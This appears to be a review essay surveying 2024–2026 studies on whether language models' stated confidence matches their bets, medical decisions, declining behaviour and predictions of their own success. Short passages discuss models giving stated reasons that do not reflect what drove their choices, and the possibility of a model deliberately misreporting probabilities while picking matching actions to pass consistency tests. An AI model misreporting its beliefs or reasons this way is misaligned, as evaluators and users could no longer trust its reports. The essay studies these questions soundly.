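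The design probably makes the gap look larger than it is. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.47 for an event that the crowd puts at 0.454. It should bet all $100 on the event to maximize its expected winnings. If seeing the crowd's forecast lowers its estimate to 0.45, it should bet all $100 against. Pal and colleagues would then record the largest possible error, although the estimate had moved by only two percentage points. Such a small shift can't explain reversals where the model's stated probability was far from the crowd's forecast, because a sensible bettor might move towards that forecast but wouldn't go past it.

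One of the two confidence measures is also doubtful. The researchers asked the model to reply "T" if it thought the event would happen and "F" if not, then compared the probabilities of the two letters. A model with a credence of 0.3 should reply "F" almost every time, so this measure would put its confidence near zero. If the crowd's forecast were 0.1, the model should bet on the event given its credence, but its measured confidence would imply betting against it. However, models' bets also conflicted with the probabilities they stated in numbers, so the faulty measure doesn't fully explain the mismatch between confidence and bets.

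### Decisions about patients

Pal and colleagues had to tell the models what to maximize. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with two tests that work whatever a model prefers. The study used four medical settings: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The model received some facts about each patient. In one conversation it stated the probability that the patient had a certain condition, and in another it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. These probabilities are about the patient, and only indirectly about the model's own reliability.

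The first test is whether a model's action helps predict the truth better than its stated probability alone. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of having a condition, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the condition in 40 patients, 20 of whom have it, and rules it out in the other 60, 10 of whom have it. Half the patients it diagnosed were ill, compared with one in six of the rest, so its diagnoses must have used information that its stated probabilities left out.

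Preferences alone can't produce this pattern. A model might diagnose everyone at 0.3 if it gives great weight to missed illnesses, nobody if it gives great weight to false alarms, or only some patients if it chooses partly at random. But if 0.3 sums up everything the model believes about each patient's chance of being ill, it faces the same decision for all 100 patients, so the ones it diagnoses should be ill no more often than the rest. Yamin and colleagues therefore don't need to know the model's preferences.

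The test assumes that a model's preferences depend only on its action and on whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gave more weight to avoiding missed illnesses in old people, and also underestimated how often they were ill. It would diagnose them more often than younger people at the same stated probability, and would fail the test even if it had reported its beliefs sincerely.

The second test is whether actions shift systematically as the stated probability rises. A model should move towards the actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues sort the stated probabilities into five groups, from lowest to highest, and check whether any set of values for the three actions would make the shift go the same way from each group to the next. A model fails only if no such values exist. The first test is not enough on its own because a model that stated random numbers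 and acted at random would reveal nothing through its actions, and so would pass.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, the last with both minimal and high reasoning. All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first test by a statistically significant margin. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers used the stated probability alone, then the probability and the action together, to predict which patients were ill. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the predictions' squared error.

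| Model | Heart disease | Diabetes | Fever | Crying | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 0.0% | 1.5% | −3.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 0.0% | −0.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 30.1% | 5.0% | 11.1% | 15.2% |

On average, the actions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 added only about 5% to 6% to the information in their stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair as an average, but in the heart disease setting every model's actions added a good deal. Some of the low figures may also make the models look more consistent than they are, because the actions of a model that defers for nearly every patient reveal almost nothing.

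On the second test, the shift was clearly in one direction in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others the data didn't rule out a flat stretch, and only Llama on fever clearly failed.

Failing the first test doesn't show that a model is concealing its beliefs. If it has a credence of 0.27 for one patient and 0.33 for another but states 0.3 for both, its choices may well reflect the difference. Random variation in the stated probability between conversations has a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues did rule out simple miscalibration as the cause, since the failures remained after they adjusted the stated probabilities to match actual frequencies.

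### Searching for an answer or giving way

Pal and colleagues also ran two experiments on models' own answers. In one, they measured confidence in the answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. They then asked the same questions again in separate conversations and told the model it could use a search tool if it was unsure. The prompt promised that the tool would give reliably correct answers. No search took place, because the researchers only needed to know whether the model would ask for one.

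The researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and checked whether the share given without searching was larger in the higher groups. This way, they didn't have to assume that a model should start searching at any particular level of confidence. A rank correlation of +1 means that the share rose at every step, and −1 means that it fell at every step. Most of the correlations were positive but well below 1. Mistral's was close to zero when the researchers used its stated confidence, and so was Llama's when they used P(True).

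This score doesn't measure the size of the change. A model could score +1 if the share of questions it answered without searching rose from 90% in the lowest group to 99% in the highest, or from 1% to 100%. If a model states nearly the same confidence for most of its answers, as many do, the order of the middle groups will depend partly on chance.

In the other experiment, the researchers replied to each answer with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether the model changed its answer. The questions covered trivia, graduate-level science, school mathematics and the output of computer programs. A consistent model should keep its answers more often when it is more confident in them. The scores use the same scale from −1 to +1.

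| Model | Consistency with P(True) | Consistency with repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | not measured |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | not measured |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | not measured |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | not measured |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

Neither column uses stated confidence, so this experiment can't show whether models act on the numbers they give. It does show that the result depends heavily on how confidence is measured. On the trivia questions, Llama scored −0.89 when the researchers used P(True) and +0.64 when they used how often the model repeated its answer, although its reactions to the challenges were the same in both calculations. Pal and colleagues accept that the measures can't all reflect one underlying belief, and that perhaps none of them does.

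Across the models, calibration correlated only weakly with consistency, or how closely a model acts in line with its confidence. The correlation averaged 0.17. Consistency correlated more strongly with accuracy on the task, at 0.51. Both figures are imprecise because they rest on seven models at most. The correlation between calibration and consistency also varied by task, averaging 0.44 for the search tool and the challenges but −0.09 for the bets on world events. Good calibration may therefore be a better guide to how a model treats its own answers than to how it bets.

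### Changing the confidence and watching the choice

These experiments can't show that confidence causes a model's choices, because a question on an obscure topic might lower the model's confidence and separately trigger a habit of declining. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in March 2026 by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, tests whether models' confidence in their own answers affects their choices.

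GPT-4o answered 63.7% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA correctly. When given the questions again, with the option to decline and a false warning that some might have no right answer, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and declined 56.6%. The researchers had measured its confidence before it could decline, using the probability it gave to its chosen option, adjusted for calibration. For each 0.1 increase in confidence, the chance of declining fell by about 12 percentage points. This effect was roughly ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia.

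In a separate prompt, the models saw their own answers and rated their confidence in them on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For all four models in the analysis, these ratings also helped to predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers allowed for the probabilities of the options. The ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so an evaluator could use them to learn things about a model's behavior that she couldn't learn from its accuracy.

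To test whether confidence affects the decision to decline, the researchers changed the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its activity differed between 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering to declining and 25 where that preference was weak. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model handled 500 new questions. It declined about 28% of these without any change, 66.5% at the strongest setting towards low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence. According to their statistical analysis, about 67% of the effect came from moving confidence between the four answers and the option to decline, and another 26% came from changing how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

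This is good evidence that something inside the model controls whether it answers, but weaker evidence that this something is confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by comparing the model's preference for its best answer with its preference for declining, so the difference in activity may partly represent an inclination to decline. That difference was also a poor guide to which answers were right. As the share of questions that Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

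A model's choices can depend on its confidence and still be far from what it was instructed to do. In the part of the study with instructed confidence thresholds, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when the threshold was only 46% and its calibrated confidence was 80%. But declining meant asking a better-informed model for advice, and the prompt mentioned no downside to asking. This may explain why GPT-4o often declined even when its confidence was well above the threshold.

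In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, published in June 2026, Freedman and Toni instead varied the information in the prompt and compared models' choices with the reasons the models gave for them. Each choice was between two options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easy they were to keep taking. The model picked one and named the attribute that mattered most. The choices did not concern the model's own answers or the probability of an event. Freedman and Toni used 400 problems, each shown in several versions, to estimate how much weight the model gave each attribute. They used these weights to predict its choices on new problems and to identify the attribute that most supported the predicted option.

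Across four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, the predictions matched 80.4% of choices, but the attribute the model named matched the estimated one only 61.0% of the time. The 61.0% figure understates the agreement because, when a prediction was wrong, the estimated attribute supported the option the model had rejected, so the model was unlikely to name it. If the attributes never matched in those cases, they matched in about 76% of the cases where the prediction was right. In some of the remaining mismatches, two attributes were nearly tied.

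Freedman and Toni then took 314 cases in which the named and estimated attributes differed, and removed one attribute at a time from the prompt. Removing the estimated attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. When they instead set the attribute to the same level for both options, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%. In these cases the models' choices were a better guide than their explanations to what had influenced them. Stated probabilities could be unreliable in a similar way, but these results concern stated reasons and don't measure how far a stated probability departs from the one behind a choice.

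### Bad betting or insincere reports

The large gap in Pal and colleagues' betting experiment seems to conflict with the small average discrepancies for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models may be more consistent, but the two studies have no models in common, so their results can't separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

GPT-4o allows a better comparison because it was tested in both the betting experiment and the study of declining to answer. It often bet against its measured confidence in future events. Yet it declined more often when it was less sure of its own answers, and it mostly stood by its confident answers when Pal and colleagues challenged them. The model's age can't explain this difference. Declining to answer when unsure is also a much more familiar task for a chatbot than betting against a market.

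The studies also set different standards. Pal and colleagues counted every bet on the wrong side as an inconsistency, while the study of declining looked only for a tendency. In that study, GPT-4o's confidence clearly affected whether it declined but left most of the variation in its choices unexplained. Yamin and colleagues' tests are lenient in another way, because they assume nothing about preferences. A model that always diagnosed illness when it stated a low probability of it, and ruled it out when it stated a high one, would pass both tests because its choices would fit those of someone who wanted to be wrong. A model that reliably bet against its own stated probabilities could therefore look very inconsistent in Pal and colleagues' study and consistent in Yamin and colleagues'.

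A gap between a model's stated confidence and its bets could arise because it reports a probability other than the one it acts on, or because it acts on the reported probability but bets badly. GPT-4o and the Gemini models bet perfectly on coin tosses, where the probability was obvious, which is evidence against bad betting as the full explanation for those models. But working out a bet on a fair coin is easier than estimating the chance of a future event, keeping track of the estimate and comparing it with a price.

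A follow-up study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, May 2026), makes the comparison more directly, using the same medical settings and models. From each model's stated probabilities and decisions, the researchers estimated the penalties it implicitly assigned to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. They then counted how often its decision was the best one given those penalties and its stated probability. In another condition, they included in the decision prompt the probability the model had stated in an earlier conversation. They also asked the models what penalties they would use.

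| Model | Fit with costs the model reported | Fit with estimated costs | Fit with estimated costs, stated probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

GPT-5 with high reasoning made the best decision by this standard in about three-quarters of cases when it had to form its own view of the patient, and in every case when it could see its earlier estimate. Its decisions seem to rest on something less exact when it can't see that number. Neither an inability to turn probabilities into decisions nor a rejection of its own estimate explains this well, because the model decided consistently and used the estimate when it could see it.

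The improvement is harder to interpret because Yamin and colleagues estimated the weight given to each outcome separately for each prompt. Some models deferred almost every time under the ordinary prompt but less often when the prompt included a probability, as though deferring now carried a larger penalty. The probability therefore changed how the models weighted the outcomes as well as the information they had about the patient. A hospital that added stated probabilities to its prompts might get more consistent decisions, but it would need to check that the model still deferred often enough.

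Pal and colleagues found a similar effect when they challenged the answers of the three open models. Asking a model to include a confidence percentage in its first answer raised its consistency score by an average of 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by repeated answers, but by only 0.01 when they used P(True). A model may use the number it has written when it responds later.

There is also weak evidence against deliberate misreporting. In their earlier study, Yamin and colleagues told models that their stated probabilities would be scored by squared error, a rule that rewards honesty. This changed the reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as asking the same question again did. Llama's reports changed considerably more, which might mean only that they depend more on wording. But a system misreporting on purpose could ignore the scoring rule, and a sophisticated enough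 one could also choose actions that match its false reports and pass both tests.

An evaluator could learn more by having a model state its estimate in the same reply as its bet, then comparing both with the probability it gave in a separate conversation. If the bet fits only the estimate given alongside it, the model's estimate has changed. If the two estimates agree and the bet fits neither, the problem is in how the model decides what to bet.

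## Whether stated confidence reflects self-knowledge

A language model's stated confidence could come from having learned that it usually does well on questions of a certain kind. Anyone with the same record could make the same forecast, just as a teacher who has marked a pupil's homework all year can predict fairly well which exam questions the pupil will get right. The model's confidence would reflect self-knowledge only if it drew on information about its own state that an observer with just the question and the record doesn't have.

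Sometimes a model's stated confidence doesn't even reflect its record of being right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to work out which answer a 17-year-old had written and state their confidence. Claude Fable 5's confidence correlated only 0.12 with whether it was right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o the correlation was negative, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 stated about 88% almost every time. The models' average confidence ranged from 62% to 88%, and a stated figure predicted which model had produced it much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The task is unusual, and models may do better on ordinary questions.

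### Putting a scoring rule in the reward

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of responses that got high rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

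Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this by subtracting the Brier loss from the reward:

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer with the highest probability p of being right and stating its confidence q as p, so it never has to give up accuracy to improve its calibration. Suppose its best guess has a 0.3 chance of being right. Stating full confidence has an expected reward of −0.4, while stating 0.3 has an expected reward of 0.09. The rule therefore discourages overconfident guesses, but the model gains nothing by declining to answer, because a guess with q = p never has a negative expected reward.

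Damani and colleagues prove that combining a reward for right answers with a proper scoring rule works if the rule's losses are bounded and the reward is large enough. The logarithmic score has unbounded losses. If it replaced the Brier loss, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of at most −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would get 0. The model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose unless its best answer had at least about a 65% chance of being right.

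*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) rewards only the model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues describe the reward as a logarithmic score with the extremes cut off. They warn that rewarding only calibration could teach a model to give wrong answers with zero confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* partly guards against this because it trains only the confidence the model states after answering.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model could often detect that information was missing. They tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and graduate-level science. In the table, lower is better for ECE and higher is better for AUROC.

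| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

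The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and halved it elsewhere, with almost no loss of accuracy. The error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21.

The third row is the most relevant to self-knowledge. It shows the results for a second model, which read the question and the first model's solution and predicted whether the solution was right, much as the teacher does. On HotpotQA this observer did almost as well as the model trained to judge itself, so good scores there needn't involve any self-knowledge. On the other datasets the self-judging model was clearly better. It may have used information that the observer lacked, but Damani and colleagues suggest that having to adjust its confidence as its answers improved during training may also have taught it something more general. The self-judging model's advantage was also weaker when they trained on mathematics.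 In that case the observer had a higher AUROC than the self-judging model on mathematics (0.78 against 0.67) and a slightly lower one elsewhere (0.55 against 0.60).

The self-judging model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. The analysis helped, but much less than the reward did. Without it, the model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the conventionally trained model for the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

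### How old habits hamper the training

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model writes. This is a problem when a model rarely writes low ones, as Wang, Luo and colleagues found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026). They asked three small open models to answer each mathematics problem ten times and state their confidence. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered at a few high values for both right and wrong answers.

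For each number that the model could write, the training changes the model's tendency to write it in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where π_i is how often the model already writes the number, u_i is the expected reward for writing it and J is the model's current average reward. Suppose a model gets 40% of some kind of problem right, but writes "95%" 99 times in 100 and "40%" once. Writing "40%" would cut its expected Brier loss from 0.54 to 0.24. But because the model so rarely writes it, the push towards "40%" is only about 0.003. If it wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be about 25 times as strong.

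When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, its calibration error fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, didn't rise. The model shifted between a few favoured confidence levels until its average confidence was closer to its accuracy. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. We'd expect this from a model that has learned which confidence levels earn a high reward.

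Their remedy is to teach the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins. They collect 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence. The target is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 20 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, so the average target still matches the success rate of 0.4. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses for each target value. It learns to state low confidence after wrong answers, but it learns the reasoning only from responses that reached the right answer.

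Wang and colleagues report that this preparation improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed about the same. It may also partly explain why their results differ from those of Damani and colleagues, whose reward did raise the AUROC. Damani and colleagues' model had an AUROC on mathematics of 0.67 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.78 when they first trained it on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. However, this extra training cut the model's accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

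### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, looked more closely at what such training teaches. They trained each of ten small open-weight models to predict its own accuracy on a question before answering it. The questions were multiple-choice, with four or ten options, and covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so success depended mostly on what they had already learned. The researchers tested the models on topics not used in training. For example, a model might train on other medical specialties and be tested on ophthalmology.

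They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. They also measured its answer consistency, by how far its probabilities were concentrated on one option:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}{\ln M}$$

Here p_i is the probability of option i and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it always picks the same one. It doesn't depend on which option is right, as these examples with four options show.

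| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation was 0.73. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of training, because the researchers read the trained confidence from a probe on the model's internal activity instead of asking for a number. The training also altered each model so much that it could no longer answer questions, so the predictions came from a modified copy that had learned to predict the original's accuracy.

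On unfamiliar medical topics, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B was more closely correlated with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was close to the model's actual accuracy on questions that the model reliably got right, but far too high on many that it reliably got wrong. In arithmetic, confidence was more closely correlated with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The other models mostly showed the same pattern.

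Yax and colleagues thought the similarity between the test and training questions explained this. Ophthalmology is quite unlike other medical specialties, whereas the arithmetic test used sums that fell between the types in the training set. To check this, they tested every trained model on all the datasets. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medical and academic questions. The confidence of models trained on medical or academic questions followed consistency on every dataset. Across 38,581 individual test questions, the further a question was from its nearest training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

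Yax and colleagues compare confidence that follows a model's consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model is using something about its own state, how settled its answer is. They compare confidence that follows accuracy to third-person knowledge, because the model has learned from its past results how well it does on certain topics, as a teacher learns this about a pupil. If they are right, the more accurate kind of confidence involves less self-knowledge, at least in the sense of looking inward. The order in which the two appeared fits this account. The models learned to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to new subjects, while they learned to follow accuracy later, and this didn't carry over.

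A probe placed halfway through the model's layers still tracked consistency but largely failed to track accuracy. This rules out the possibility that the probe at the end was merely copying the answer probabilities, which the model computes from its final layer.

The models were small, and none of them reasoned before answering. A larger model might notice a mistake while working through a problem.

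### Errors a model makes every time

Suppose a hospital's model learned an outdated drug dose from old guidelines and gives it whenever anyone asks. If the model's confidence depends on how consistently it gives an answer, it will be as confident in this dose as in a correct one. Asking again in a new conversation won't reveal the error, because the model will give the same answer. Offering it a bet on the answer probably won't reveal the error either, because the model will accept.

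A model can make such errors and still score well on calibration. If it gives 100 answers with complete consistency and 90 are right, it can learn to state 90% confidence in each. Like Model A in the first section, it would then be perfectly calibrated without indicating which ten answers are wrong.

On the medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess among four options, although its actual accuracy on many questions was close to zero. A model that picks the option to which it assigns the highest probability will always give that option at least 25%, because the probabilities of the four options add up to 100%. A model can identify a firm but mistaken belief from its record of similar mistakes, as the models did in arithmetic, but not from the strength of the belief alone.

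People may have the same limitation. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, who found that people's confidence in what they perceive follows the consistency of their judgments more closely than the accuracy.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports a test in which two models answered 100 trivia questions, then answered each one three more times. All three extra answers agreed with the wrong one in four of the first model's nine errors and two of the second model's eight. The confidence the models stated in words separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement among the answers did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 against 0.765 and 0.790. Stated confidence may therefore reflect something besides consistency, although three extra answers measure consistency only crudely and there were only 17 errors.

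To find the outdated dose, the hospital needs evidence from outside the model, such as current guidelines or an answer key. A second model could help, unless it learned from the same outdated guidelines.

### The same answer from the model or the user

If stated confidence reflected only what a model knows about a question, it wouldn't depend on who proposed the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, published in June 2026, tested this with six open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The researchers placed the same answer, word for word, in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be right.

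The models were more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for phrases such as "somewhat high". The difference varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35.4 points for the larger Qwen3 model and 1.5 for the larger Llama 3.1.

The researchers suggest that users present a model's answer as their own when they ask for its confidence, because this improved calibration. But they tested all four options for every question, including those the model would never have chosen, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. With so many wrong answers, anything that lowers an overconfident model's stated confidence will improve its calibration. The experiment is good evidence that models express more confidence in answers attributed to them, but much weaker evidence that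 their confidence is more accurate when an answer seems to come from someone else.

In a small test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found a less uniform pattern when models reviewed software repairs. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own repairs an average 74% chance of working, compared with 51% for Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini also rated GPT's repairs higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. GPT's repairs worked more often than Gemini's in the main experiment, so part of each difference may be justified, but all the estimates were too high.

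### Confidence under opposition

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested whether models lower their confidence when an opponent argues against them. Ten models took part in 60 debates on policy questions, each with an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After every speech, each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to about 100.

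| Debate | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Against the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Against the same model, told the odds were even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

By the end of debates between different models, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to about 167% on average. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides put their own chance at 75% or more. One debater can reasonably become more confident after hearing a weak speech from an opponent, but the opponent should then become less confident, so the average over both sides shouldn't rise. It rose even when both debaters were the same model and were told in the prompt that each had exactly a 50% chance.

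This design has the advantage that nobody needs to decide who won. It has a weakness in the wording, because the prompt called the number a bet and asked models to think of it in dollars. A bettor who thought she had a 60% chance could sensibly stake all $100 at even odds, so a high bet needn't mean a high probability. But the models that had been told the odds were even began with an average of exactly 50, which suggests that they mostly took the number as a probability. (The average conceals some variation, from 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for GPT-4o mini.)

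These models date from early 2025 or before. Prasad and Nguyen also mention a study of college debaters, who on average put their chance of winning at 65% before a debate, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did. So language models are not alone in starting out overconfident. Their rise in confidence during the debate is harder to justify, because each model had read its opponent's earlier speeches before giving its later estimates.

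### Predicting success at a task

A model judging a single answer can at least use how strongly it favors that answer. A coding agent predicting whether a repair will work must also foresee what will happen over dozens of steps, so the record of past attempts should matter more.

Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

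In one experiment with $1 contracts, each model received nine offers in a row and learned the result after every contract it accepted. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model would break even on average if it accepted every contract, and make an average of 50 cents per offer if it accepted only those it could complete. Despite repeated failures, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50% on the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon accepted only about half the contracts and its profits rose, but it had become no better at telling which tasks it could solve. It had mostly become more cautious, which the prompt encouraged by describing failure as a sign of overconfidence.

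The models' decisions mostly matched their stated chances of success. After allowing for some aversion to risk, Barkan and colleagues could explain nearly all the decisions by assuming that each model accepted a contract when its estimated chance of success reached a certain minimum. The models lost money because their estimates were too high, whereas in the betting experiment by Pal and colleagues, the bets often didn't match the estimates.

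The choice of tasks limits what the contracts can show about self-knowledge. The solvable tasks were those that every model in the original group could solve, and the rest were those that every model failed. A model could therefore do well by recognizing which tasks are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything particular about itself.

Barkan and colleagues tested longer work by giving ten models 499 software repairs, with up to 70 actions each, and asking for a new confidence estimate after every action. All the models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Over the first few steps, the Sonnet models' confidence separated successes from failures increasingly well, because it rose quickly on tasks they would complete. Later it also rose on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC fell below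 its starting value. Models that reasoned before replying did no better than the others.

Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates before, during and after 100 harder repairs. A separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the repairs, gave the estimates, so they measure how well a model can judge a copy of itself. The last row before the actual success rates shows estimates from reviewers who were told to look for bugs first.

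| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

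Estimates fell during the work by about as much on repairs that succeeded as on repairs that failed, so the fall does not seem to reflect growing awareness of trouble. For Claude, the fall was slightly larger on the successes (46 points against 38). Confidence rose again when the reviewer saw the finished repair. Claude's average estimates were closest to its actual success rate halfway and three-quarters of the way through, when they were 10 points too high and 10 points too low, respectively. Yet its AUROC at both stages was 0.52, hardly better than chance.

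The estimates the models made before starting work suggest that they were relying on similar cues. All three predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Looking for bugs affected the models differently. It lowered GPT's estimates by about as much for good repairs (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points), so an evaluator could have improved the estimates more by adjusting the original numbers. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for good repairs and 16 for bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, though with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. In one task, a one-line repair added a missing field to a library catalogue's search. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the code further, found that a later step would leave the field out of the results,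 and gave 25%. The repair failed. The second estimate was better because that reviewer read more of the code, which a different model or a human programmer could also have done.

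## What people who rely on the answers need

A student who asks a chatbot where David Soul comes from usually sees an answer, perhaps with an explanation, but no probability, so she has to judge from the wording how far to trust it. Even if an evaluator finds that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the student may not benefit from them.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, but not its confidence, and gave the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence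 by the probabilities it gave to the options or, for trivia, by P(True).

| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
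| GPT-4o, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

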